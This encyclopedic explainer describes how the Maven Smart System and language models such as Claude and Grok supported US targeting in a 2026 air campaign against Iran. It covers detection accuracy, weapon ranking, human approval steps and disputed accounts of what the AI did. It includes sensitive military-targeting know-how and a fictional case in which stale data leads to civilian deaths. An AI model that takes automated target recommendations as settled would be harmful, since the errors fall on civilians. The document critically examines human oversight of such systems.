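# Maven and other AI systems in the US air campaign against Iran in 2026

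## The war, and how US forces choose targets

The Maven Smart System (Maven) is a software platform that US military staffs use to find, manage and assign targets. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, builds most of it. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that runs US military operations in the Middle East, used Maven and other AI tools in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the campaign's first phase, which lasted 38 days, according to a White House count cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). How much AI contributed to the pace of the strikes, and to the errors made, is disputed.

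### The course of the war

President Donald Trump ordered the attack on the afternoon of 27 February, Washington time, while the United States and Iran were still negotiating over Iran's nuclear program. Shortly after 10 a.m. the next day, Tehran time, US Central Command (CENTCOM) announced that it and "partner forces" had begun bombing. US warships fired Tomahawk cruise missiles, the Army fired rockets from truck-mounted launchers, and B-2 bombers attacked fortified ballistic missile sites. CENTCOM said its targets also included air defenses, airfields and the command posts of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which answers directly to Iran's supreme leader.

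Israeli aircraft targeted Iran's leadership. The opening attack hit three gatherings of senior officials within half a minute and killed Ali Khamenei, who had been supreme leader since 1989. The same morning, a missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab.

Iran began firing missiles at Israel and the Gulf states about two and a half hours after CENTCOM's announcement. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf, and fuel prices rose around the world. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. The bombing went on through March. On 30 March the US began flying B-52 bombers over Iranian territory, a sign that it no longer much feared Iran's air defenses. But Iran shot down an American F-15E fighter four days later.

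On 7 April Trump announced a two-week ceasefire, brokered by Pakistan, which ended the 38-day campaign. Talks in Islamabad then failed, and on 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports. Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April. In June US forces struck Iran again after a US helicopter went down near the strait. A week later the US and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that was supposed to end the war.

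The memorandum held for three weeks. In early July Iran attacked three commercial ships in the strait, and the US answered with air strikes. By 13 July the US had struck Iran three days in a row. *Why has the US restarted strikes against Iran now?* (Bull, Gardenswartz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration told lawmakers it was defending US interests and civilian traffic, a much narrower purpose than it had in February. A day later Trump reimposed the blockade he had lifted in June and threatened to hit power plants and bridges the following week unless Iran returned to negotiations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump resumes Iran port blockade and threatens strikes on energy targets* (2026).

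The fighting slowed in August and picked up in September. In October Trump said there would be no more strikes before the US midterm elections on 3 November, but on 2 November US forces hit Qeshm Island, in the strait. Officials told Stewart and Holland (2026, *US carries out 'defensive' strikes on Iran's Qeshm Island, officials say*) that the strikes were limited and defensive, a response to Iranians using surface-to-air missiles against US assets. One official said the strikes did not mean a return to major combat operations.

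As of early December, the war continues. On 30 November, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in the spring. A few days later, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Iran was repeating its demands for ending the war and that Trump was saying new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

Most of the argument about AI concerns this first phase of 38 days. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made their best-known statements about AI on 11 and 12 March, less than two weeks into the bombing, so they could not have been describing the later, sporadic strikes around the strait.

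### How a staff builds a target list

US forces had a procedure for choosing targets long before they had AI to help with it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* lays it out in six steps, following a description by Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

1. A commander asks for options in a specific scenario, for example a war in which Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz.
2. An intelligence directorate goes through satellite imagery, signals intelligence (intercepted communications and radar emissions) and other sources, and builds a database of thousands of possible targets. It also draws up the no-strike list, a database of places such as schools and hospitals that US forces must not attack.
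3. A "weaponeer", a specialist in the effects of munitions, matches the targets with the weapons available.
4. A lawyer tells the commander what consequences each possible strike could have.
5. Planners in the Strategy and Plans Directorate turn the list of possible targets into a plan for the war.
6. The operations staff uses the plan's guidance to write air tasking orders, which assign missions to the units that will fly them.

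Most of the information about a target enters at the second step. The weaponeer has to know whether a building is concrete or sheet metal, and the lawyer has to know who is inside and what is next door. Both depend largely on what the intelligence staff has recorded, so a mistake in the database can pass through every later step without anyone breaking a rule. CENTCOM gets some of this data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and staffs can check it against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency if they have time. Preliminary findings about the Minab school point to an out-of-date database entry.

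Joshi's list has no separate step for approval. The commander asks for the options, hears the legal advice and makes the decision. Under US joint doctrine, the commander of an operation can approve targets or delegate that authority to subordinates, but some especially sensitive targets need the approval of the defense secretary or the president. Analysts, weaponeers and lawyers prepare and advise. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order goes out, and much of the later dispute over AI is about whether they really do.

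The list also leaves out what happens after the orders go out. After an attack, analysts study new imagery and other reports to judge what the weapon did, and the commander may decide to hit the same place again. Soldiers call the whole sequence, from detecting a target to attacking it and assessing the damage, the kill chain. When officials say that AI has shortened the kill chain, they may mean any part of it.

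Press reports on this war often use counts of targets, strikes and munitions interchangeably, though these are different numbers. A target is a place, object or person that someone has approved for attack. One staff might list an airfield as a single target, while another lists each hangar and fuel tank separately and counts a dozen. A single target may also take several munitions.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

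The six steps describe deliberate targeting, which means attacking targets that a staff has studied and listed in advance, often over months or years. The fortified missile sites that the B-2s bombed on the first day are typical. Because such sites do not move, planners can work out long before a war which bomb would get through the roof, and the lawyer has time to review the file.

Dynamic targeting means attacking targets that appear or move during the fighting, with little time for study. On 29 November US aircraft destroyed an Iranian drone boat in the strait. According to ABC News, CENTCOM said the boat had not yet laid any mines. CENTCOM did not publicly classify the attack, but it fits the definition because nobody could have put that particular boat on a target list in January. Someone still had to identify the boat, choose a weapon, consider who else was nearby and get approval before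 the boat laid its mines.

Many attacks fall between the two. Khamenei's compound was a fixed address that any intelligence service could have had on file for decades, but the attackers also had to know when he and his officials would be meeting there. Similarly, planners may know a mobile missile launcher's brigade, its garrison and the sort of road it uses, but they still have to find the vehicle on the day.

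Fast targeting was possible without AI, but it took many people. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, quotes an assessment of the cell that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the assessment, the cell is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history. It had more than two thousand staff. Much of the change that officials attribute to software may be in how many people the work needs.

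### Where Maven came from

Project Maven began because the US military had too few trained analysts to watch its drone video. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan carried far more cameras than the military had analysts, and CSIS reports that in some cases they filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. Satellites added still more images to review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images.

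In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, under the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, to bring AI to this work. It used computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images and video. According to Klare, the project's first job was to sort drone footage from the Middle East and pick out possible militant hideouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was the project's founding director, later said that before such technology his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Cukor has reason to make the old way sound bad, and his figures are rough. But the complaint is common. Staffs kept their information in separate systems that could not exchange it, and people carried printouts from one terminal to another.

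Google was an early partner in Maven. Defense One credits the company with designing it, which seems too strong for a program that the Pentagon founded and ran; CSIS describes Google as one early technology partner. Many Google employees protested against working on military AI, and the company withdrew in 2018. Palantir replaced it shortly afterwards and has been the main contractor since. It has expanded the work well beyond drone video, to a platform that collects data from many kinds of sources and recommends possible moves.

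The name Maven now covers two things. Project Maven is a Pentagon program whose work includes the computer-vision models that recognize targets. The Maven Smart System is the platform where staff officers see what those models have found, along with much other information. Responsibility for them started with the office of the undersecretary for intelligence, and the Biden administration split it in 2022. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took the imagery work, including the production of computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licenses and managed its text functions. On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that oversight of the platform move entirely to the Chief Digital and AI Office.

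### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Klare describes Maven as a decision-support program. A decision-support system informs or recommends while a person decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy drone is a long-standing example. Its operators choose the area and the type of radar before launch, but not the particular radar. The drone circles the area until it detects a radar of that type, then dives into it.

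Judging by the Pentagon's public demonstrations, Maven is of the first kind. In the sequence CSIS describes, the software marks a possible target on the screen and a user selects it. The software then lists aircraft or other weapons that could reach the target, and the user compares them and orders the strike. Maven produces targeting recommendations, which are possible targets or ways to attack them. A recommendation leads to a strike only if a person with the authority approves it.

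This distinction mattered in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the AI company that supplied Claude, the large language model in Maven. A large language model is AI trained on text, which can summarize, answer questions and draft plans. The dispute arose in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic had no such objection to Claude's use in Maven, where a person orders the strike.

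The two kinds of system could use the same detection software, weapon ranking and link to the unit that fires, and differ only in whether the last step waits for a human. The definition also doesn't specify how much that person must do. An officer who spends an hour with the imagery and one who clicks "approve" after five seconds are both formally using decision support.

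## How the Maven Smart System works

Maven combines intelligence from many sources on one map and marks possible targets. When people approve a target, the same software passes it to a weapon and later stores the damage report. The US government owns the platform (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Unpublished Palantir documentation reviewed by CSIS lists six baseline capabilities: battlespace management, target management, AI-enabled planning, computer-vision detections, help in deciding what intelligence can be shared with allies, and generative AI.

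Outsiders know much more about Maven's workflow than about its results. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) gives the best independent account of that workflow. Probasco's team, from a Georgetown University research center, interviewed soldiers and contractors and watched a development exercise in June 2023. It was part of Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-response force, has tested and modified Maven. The study deliberately omits technical details because US forces were already using the system. The main source on what Maven's screens look like is a demonstration that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave in March 2026 at a conference held by Palantir, the system's vendor. Given that setting, the demonstration would naturally feature a case that works. The website behind Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* published a transcript.

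The results are mostly secret. The Pentagon classifies the program's budget and for years has exempted the project from reporters' freedom-of-information requests, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Neither CENTCOM nor Palantir has published how often the software was wrong in Iran.

### From separate feeds to one map

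CENTCOM's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by Manson that CSIS cites. In May 2026 Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the number was now higher. The sources include drone video, satellite photographs, radar images (which satellites can take through cloud and at night), ground radar, intercepted signals and social media posts. Terrill reports that, according to officials, the system also processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Some of that text comes from US units, as the Marine Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand.

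These sources provide data in incompatible formats. A frame of drone video comes with the camera's position and angle, which software can use to calculate where an object is on the ground. An intercepted radio call may give only a rough area. An entry in a military database has coordinates, a category such as "barracks", and perhaps a date. To show all of these on one map, the software has to convert each into a record with a place, a time and a type.

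Palantir calls its data model the Ontology. Stephen Pimentel's Blaze Media commentary, *Inside the Pentagon-Palantir 'digital twin' unleashed on Iran in Epic Fury* (2026), describes it as a database of objects, properties and links. A missile launcher, for instance, would be an object, its last known position would be a property, and a link would connect the launcher to its brigade. An officer could then look up everything within five kilometers of the launcher without knowing which sensor recorded it. Pimentel worries that analysts end up working with objects that software has already structured instead of interpreting the raw feeds. That seems a fair concern, especially about old records, because a ten-year-old entry on a map can look much like a sighting from this morning unless the screen displays its age prominently.

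Before Maven, staffs did this work in what Stanley called "about eight or nine systems" and moved detections between them by hand. Stanley did not name the systems, but Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* suggests what they contained. Some analysts studied drone feeds, satellite images and maps. Others tracked the weapons in the region, the aircraft that could deliver them and the tankers that might have to refuel those aircraft. Probasco's interviews do not confirm the number of systems, but the study also found that without Maven the process was manual and prone to error, from collecting data to giving permission to fire.

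By Stanley's account, Project Maven began with the hypothesis that US forces would win if they had AI, and its staff installed detection models everywhere they could. Then, at a Scarlet Dragon exercise, they found that better detections did little good in an operations center that ran on whiteboards and PowerPoint slides. "The real issue is workflow," Stanley said. Connecting the systems took seven years. Much of what Maven does is therefore ordinary data integration, which would save time even without the detection models.

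Integration also changes how errors spread. An officer who retypes coordinates from a printout may get a digit wrong, but may also notice that the coordinates look odd. In a shared system, a wrong record appears on every screen at once, and people who see it on several screens may think that several sources have confirmed it.

Maven can restrict the information each user sees and adapt the screen to that person's role or clearance. According to Probasco, this feature helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise.

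### How the software detects objects

Maven's detection models are convolutional neural networks, according to Sandboxx. These networks run small filters over an image. The first layers detect edges and textures, and later layers combine those into larger patterns, such as a row of wheels or the outline of a hull. Developers train the network on pictures that people have labeled, adjusting it until its output matches the labels. According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, the training set contains at least 4 million images of military objects such as warships.

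When the network finds a match in new imagery, Maven draws a yellow box around the object, adds a label and records the location. Detectors like this normally also score each possible box, and someone has to decide how high the score must be for the box to appear on the screen. With a lower threshold, staff miss fewer launchers but have to check more false matches, such as water trucks. The Pentagon has not published the thresholds it used in Iran.

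Training data can be hard to get. When Maven's developers tried to build a submarine detector, they learned that the Navy's P-8 patrol planes erased their hard drives after every mission, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. A model that works well on its training pictures may also do worse somewhere else. Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw the project in its first year, told reporters that a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals missing from the training videos. IBTimes UK quotes him as saying that this made the first five days of a deployment so important for refining the algorithm. Analysts corrected wrong labels during those days, and the corrections went back into the model.

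A person still has to accept or reject each detection that the staff wants to use. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early test of this step at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in summer 2020. A program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a target. Soldiers checked the same pictures and confirmed that the target was a decommissioned tank. The system then sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher.

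Those soldiers had one tank to think about. An officer in Manson's book, whom Kraus quotes, described agreeing with the algorithm much faster: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This may have been reasonable if the detections were easy.

Users could also turn a model off, and did so during Scarlet Dragon when they saw its accuracy fall. Probasco describes one case in which soldiers noticed that changing weather was making an algorithm perform worse and worked with the developers to improve it. The developers followed a 90-day cycle of building, testing and feedback, and a contractor, MORSE Corporation, also set up continuous testing. The Pentagon has not released those test results, which would answer many questions about Maven's accuracy.

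### How accurate the detections are

The published accuracy figures are few and mostly old, and they don't all measure the same thing. The earliest is from December 2017. A week into combat trials in the Middle East, an algorithm for video from ScanEagle drones identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

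Maven's first deployment in Somalia began the same month. According to Manson, the special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later came to value it somewhat more, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

These two figures could both be right, even for the same model. Suppose there are 100 vehicles in an area, and the model draws boxes around 80 of them and around 120 rocks and sheds. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 60 percent of its boxes are wrong. Engineers call the share of vehicles found recall (here 80 percent) and the share of boxes that are right precision (here 40 percent). A single "accuracy" figure can hide low recall, which means that missile launchers escape, or low precision, which means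 that targeting staff have to discard many false detections and might attack one they fail to discard.

According to Nordot's account of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, soldiers working with various kinds of imagery correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow. The comparison covers only tanks, which are easy to identify because they are large and have a distinctive shape. Maven's advantage was the number of images it could process.

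*Point, click, destroy* reports that US forces used Maven to find Russian targets and pass their locations to the Ukrainians. Long after that began, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometer it assessed. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometers would produce 10,000 false detections. If the area had 20 real launchers and the software found every one, only about one detection in 500 would be a launcher. A staff could reduce the number by raising the threshold or by ignoring every label except "launcher", but it would still need people or some other source of information to sort the detections.

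None of this gives an error rate for Iran. CSIS writes that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically since its 2023–2024 exercises. That is plausible given how much computer vision has improved, but CSIS gives no new detection figures. Iran's terrain and missile launchers also differ from the terrain and targets the models handled in Ukraine. It would therefore be a guess to apply the 60 percent figure to the strikes of March 2026 or to assume that the problem has gone away.

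Better detection would solve only part of the problem. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 meters away that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who lost an arm and whose two friends died, told NPR that the three men in the vehicle were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim that it had harmed civilians. If Barakat's account is right, the algorithm still did its job of finding vehicles correctly, but a person had to work out who was inside.

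### From the target list to the damage report

Once an analyst accepts a detection, it can go onto the target list. Stanley did this on stage with a "left click, right click, left click." According to a news report that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted, the demonstration combined satellite imagery with flight tracking and other feeds, and narrowed the possible targets to one car in a parking lot.

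The list looks like the boards that office teams use to track tasks. Each target is a card that staff move from column to column. Stanley said each column involves a different type of decision. Flecto's summary of the video lists four columns: deliberate, dynamic, in execution and complete. Staff still perform their usual duties, and in the exercises Probasco studied, they used Maven to send strike requests up the chain of command for approval. Moving a card doesn't make a target lawful, and the published accounts don't show what evidence a card must contain before someone can move it.

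The next part of the software matches targets with weapons by comparing and ranking the aircraft, missiles or guns within reach. CSIS lists time to strike, distance and fuel among the constraints, and Sandboxx also lists the positions of friendly troops. According to Flecto's summary of the demonstration, the software also considers whether an aircraft carries a suitable missile, and the criteria are configurable. In the summary's example, the best match is an aircraft, call sign STRYKER1, that is 4 minutes and 23 seconds from the target.

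The ranking of aircraft depends on how much weight the staff gives each factor. Suppose one aircraft can reach the target in 4 minutes but will then need a tanker, while another needs 11 minutes and has plenty of fuel. The first ranks higher if the staff gives most of the weight to time, and the second ranks higher if it gives most of the weight to fuel. Palantir has not published the formula, so it's unclear how Maven trades one factor against another. The published criteria also don't include expected harm to civilians. CSIS writes that Maven brings information about the civilian population into the same interface, so a user can take it into account, but this doesn't mean the ranking does so automatically.

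Maven's role in transmitting a strike order depends on the weapon. According to Sandboxx, by 2023 Maven could generate fire missions through the Army's artillery computer system during operations in the Middle East, and since June 2025 it has also exchanged data with the Army's system for planning helicopter and other aviation missions. The Pentagon says that in a recent Scarlet Dragon exercise, a rocket-launcher crew received targeting data through Maven while practicing how to load and deploy the launcher from a transport plane.

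In May 2026, a Palantir representative gave the defense publisher Janes an example of the connection extending to an aircraft, according to Rozouvan in *Special Report*. The platform sent a message over Link 16, a military data network, directly to the aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. A Palantir executive told Janes that a human remains in the loop and that the system can adapt to how much the military wants to automate, within the law. These are the vendor's claims about its product, and they don't establish that CENTCOM used this arrangement in Iran.

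After the strike, users watch the target through the same sensor feeds, and Maven stores the damage assessment. Flecto's summary of the demonstration ends with a report that lists the target as more than 95 percent destroyed, with no collateral damage. It's not clear whether software or a person filled in those fields. The assessment affects the next target list, so a mistake can waste a bomb on a wreck or leave a working launcher off the list.

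### What the language models add

Everything described so far can work without a language model. Defense One argues that Claude is an add-on because the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage are older than any large language model. Palantir supplies language models to Maven through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects a model to the data and tools that the user has permission to use.

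The simplest use is asking questions in plain language. An officer can type "Which launchers have moved since yesterday?" instead of setting filters on a map. In systems of this kind, software typically retrieves the relevant records and passes them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer. It can summarize a long intelligence report in the same way. The documentation that CSIS reviewed describes a tool called Maven Threads, for working with documents that users upload, and an LLM-powered library of the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners, a task that takes up a lot of staff time.

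Language models may also help find patterns too large for a person to see on a screen. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told Manson that they can process thousands of computer-vision detections and identify patterns over time. For example, a model might search three weeks of vehicle sightings and flag that trucks of one type tend to return to the same tunnel before dawn. An analyst would still want to check the sightings, because some of the "trucks" will be detection errors and a language model can produce a very convincing description of a pattern that is only noise.

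Batir also said the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. In military planning, a course of action usually means a plan for a whole operation, but in Stanley's demonstration it meant choosing the best aircraft or weapon for one target, which doesn't require a language model. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how staffs analyze the mission, develop several feasible options, test them in wargames and let the commander choose. A language model can draft such options quickly. Park and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature these systems are.

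Two more tools let users build their own functions. Maven Agent Studio is for making assistants that can access an organization's information and software tools, and Maven Logic is a no-code tool for building and testing functions that use a language model. Such an assistant could check every new detection near a given road and draft a note for the watch officer. Palantir's public examples only partly show how this works in practice. In its 2023 demonstration, an analyst chatted with an assistant and got proposed courses of action, but the company was still planning these features. A March 2026 Palantir blog post described agents that answer questions about detections from other companies' software and suggest next steps.

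Sources disagree about whether the language model, Claude, helped choose targets in Iran. Defense One, relying on Shashank Joshi, reports that Claude helps coordinate the other modules but does not directly recommend targets. Park and colleagues cite reports that it helps prioritize potential targets. The two accounts may be closer than they sound. If an officer asks Claude to summarize 40 possible targets, it has to list one first, and the officer will probably read that one most carefully.

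A language model can also introduce new mistakes. It may invent a detail or leave out an important one, such as the year of a database entry. Manson is particularly concerned about models that suggest escalation. In an interview carried by Texas Public Radio (2026), Manson said some people in the Pentagon were adding guardrails to the prompts by instructing the model to check that a proposal doesn't escalate. Manson's sources claimed this worked rather well, but Manson thought it needed continual testing. That seems right, since an instruction in a prompt makes a bad answer less likely but can't rule it out.

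### An illustrative case: one missile launcher

The following fictional case shows where errors can enter. Its steps follow Stanley's demonstration and CSIS's description of the software, but the truck, the warehouse and the mistakes are invented. A military staff is looking for mobile missile launchers in western Iran.

1. At 9:10 a satellite photographs an industrial estate. The detection model draws a yellow box around a long truck next to a warehouse and labels it a missile launcher. The truck is actually carrying drilling pipe. There is a real launcher two streets away, under netting, and the model misses it. An analyst can reject the false box, but the real launcher has no box to draw anyone's attention.

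2. The analyst opens the detection and isn't sure. The cab looks right and the load doesn't. Maven also displays a database record for the same coordinates, according to which the warehouse belongs to a missile brigade. That record is eleven years old. The brigade has since left, and a food wholesaler now rents the building. The software has matched the location correctly, so it raises no alarm. The analyst takes the record as a second piece of evidence and accepts the label.

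3. Three clicks put the truck on the target board, and the analyst adds the warehouse. Software attaches the picture, the coordinates and the old record. A targeting officer checks the no-strike list, which doesn't include the wholesaler. The lawyer asks who uses the building, and the answer comes from the same record. By now three people have reviewed the target, but none of them has any information about the warehouse that is less than eleven years old. A month of recent images would have shown delivery vans and workers' cars, but someone would have had to ask for them.

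4. The software ranks two aircraft. One can arrive in five minutes with a large bomb, the other in twelve with a smaller one. The staff has set the ranking to favor speed, so the first aircraft is at the top. An officer could choose the smaller bomb to protect people nearby. But the officer believes that the only people nearby are soldiers, and follows the ranking.

5. A commander approves both targets, and the software sends the coordinates to the aircraft. The satellite picture is now 40 minutes old. The truck could have left, or a school bus could have stopped beside it. Live video from a drone would reveal either, but the nearest drone is watching another road. The pilot confirms the order and releases the bomb.

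6. A new satellite image arrives that afternoon. The software displays it next to the first one, and an analyst compares them and reports the launcher and the warehouse destroyed, with no collateral damage. The database still lists the warehouse as military, so the analyst has no reason to count the dead as civilians. Both cards move to "complete". The picture of the truck, now with a confirmed label, may go into the training data, where it will make the next version of the model slightly more likely to mistake drilling equipment for a missile launcher.

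## Other AI systems US forces used

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Adm. Cooper as saying on 11 March that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" against Iran. The phrase does not identify any product. Public information about particular systems comes mostly from anonymous officials, a lawsuit in Mississippi, a Senate hearing and one think-tank article, and its quality varies a lot.

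| System | What it does | Evidence of use in the 38-day campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Language model inside Maven | Strong that staffs used it; disputed whether it helped choose targets |
| Grok (xAI) | Language model inside Maven by June 2026 | Weak, especially for the opening weeks |
| Air Force special operations warning tool | Converts Top Secret threat reports into Secret ones for aircrews | Strong that crews used it; no public data on the aircraft it saved |
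| Air Force special operations video tools | Help analysts process drone video and share the results | The same general's testimony, with less detail |
| Lattice (Anduril) | Combines data from many sensors | One unsourced sentence by an Air Force officer |

### Claude: interface or target picker?

Anthropic was the first developer of leading AI models to put them on classified US networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude there, and a CSIS explainer said that Anthropic had powered Maven's language functions "to date". Claude was still on those networks when the war began, although President Trump had just ordered federal agencies to stop using it. According to Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026), the Pentagon used the model in the attack within hours of the ban and was reportedly still using it on 4 March.

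There is little doubt that US staffs used Claude during the campaign, but it is much less clear what they used it for. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that lists "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Simulating battle scenarios could mean asking the model how Iran might respond if US aircraft destroyed a certain group of radars, which would be help with a war plan and quite different from identifying a building to bomb.

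According to passages from a Washington Post report copied by the link blog skybrian-links, two people told the newspaper that while the US was planning a possible attack on Iran, "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. One person said that combining Maven and Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into "real-time operations". The Post also reported that the AI tools evaluate strikes afterwards.

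This passage describes only planning before the war, and it mentions hundreds of targets, whereas US forces struck more than 1,000 on the first day. At least some of the list came from elsewhere. In a statement quoted by Hvylya, the Israeli military said it had worked with the Americans "for thousands of hours" to build a target bank.

The Post's sources also credited "Maven, powered by Claude", so it is unclear which part of Maven did what. Maven's detection models record where an object is, and military databases hold coordinates for fixed sites. Claude could have copied those coordinates into an answer without working them out itself.

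"Suggested" is just as vague. Suppose an officer asks for coastal missile sites that could threaten tankers. Claude might turn the question into a database search and return 300 sites that analysts had already entered. It might also compare those sites with the commander's priorities and list the ones it judges most important first. Or it might read intelligence reports, notice that trucks from a missile factory keep stopping at a warehouse, and propose the warehouse as a target although nobody had listed it. A source could honestly say that Maven and Claude suggested targets in any of these cases, but Claude's influence on who gets bombed would be very different in each.

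Defense One gives the most modest account of Claude's role, describing it as an add-on to Maven and a sophisticated interface. It notes that Maven's other parts are older and that Palantir's software offered other AI models before Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks. This shows that Maven could run without Claude, but not how much Claude did while it was in use.

Defense One's other argument, that Claude doesn't directly recommend targets, is more important, but Joshi is its only source. The Wall Street Journal's phrase "target identification" suggests otherwise. So does a Pentagon logistics programmer, quoted by Defense One from the local news site Week in Worcester, who said the department had been integrating "a Claude-based system" with "many core operational decisions". Defense One thinks this misdescribes Claude's role at CENTCOM, and the quotation is too general to show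 whether Claude recommends targets.

A log of officers' questions and Claude's answers would settle most of the dispute. Investigators could check whether each target Claude named was already in the database before the officer asked. They might also learn whether Claude ranked the targets itself or merely passed on the ranking from a fixed scoring formula. They could then compare Claude's lists with the strike orders to see how often officers changed the ranking or rejected a target. A simpler test would be to put the same questions to Maven with Claude switched off and see which targets disappear from the results. The Pentagon and Palantir have not published such logs or tests.

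The safest conclusion is that Claude searched and summarized information, since language models usually do that in military software. Ben Van Roo, who runs the defense software startup Legion Intelligence, described the usual role as "chat and advanced search functions", according to Hvylya, though he thought the Iran campaign might have involved something more ambitious. Claude plausibly ranked targets too. Two people described ranking, and an officer could request it by adding a sentence to a question. If Claude did rank targets, the order could have influenced which ones US forces struck first. None of these accounts describes a case in which Claude found a target that no analyst had listed.

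Claude may also have helped write and test Maven's own software. CSIS raises the possibility that the government or its contractors used Anthropic's coding tools for this, but neither has confirmed it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said in March only that Claude "has a good use case on coding".

### Grok and the Stanley declaration

The claim that US forces used Grok in bombing Iran comes from a lawsuit over air pollution. Grok is the language model of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. On 14 April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in federal court in Mississippi, alleging that the company was running gas turbines to power its data centers without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires. On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case to seek its dismissal. It attached a sworn declaration by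 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, on Grok's importance to national security.

Dramatic headlines followed, including Iran Herald's *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, reprinted from the Russian state outlet RT, and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. Stanley's word was "munitions", which covers bombs as well as missiles. eWeek notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own.

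The bigger problem is that government lawyers supplied the subject of Stanley's sentence. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), they wrote that Grok, working through Maven, had enabled US forces to attack 2,000 separate targets with more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours, but their quotation from Stanley begins only after they name Grok. According to Iran Herald, Stanley's sentence starts with "MSS frontier workflows", MSS being the Maven Smart System. An Agence France-Presse story, Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, also credits Maven with enabling the strikes.

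RT alone is a poor source for the exact wording, but AFP's version agrees on the main point. "Frontier workflows" probably means Maven functions that use a leading language model, which could be Claude as easily as Grok.

Stanley called the result a testament to the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model", the version of Grok that xAI supplies to the government. The wording suggests that Grok was in use during those 96 hours but doesn't state this outright, and none of the passages that the lawyers quoted gives a date for when Grok was added to Maven. Common Dreams adds that Stanley did not identify any of the 2,000 targets.

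Other evidence makes it unlikely that US forces used Grok at the start of the campaign. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the deal on 23 February, five days before the first strikes, when officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult. On 15 March, Warren's *Letter to Hegseth re Grok in classified systems* (2026) objected to the reported decision to give xAI access, citing concerns at the National Security Agency and another federal agency. The next day TechCrunch, as relayed by Claw Times, reported the Pentagon's position that Grok had been "onboarded" to classified infrastructure but was "not yet being used" in a classified setting. Maven runs on classified networks, and by then the US had been bombing Iran for more than two weeks.

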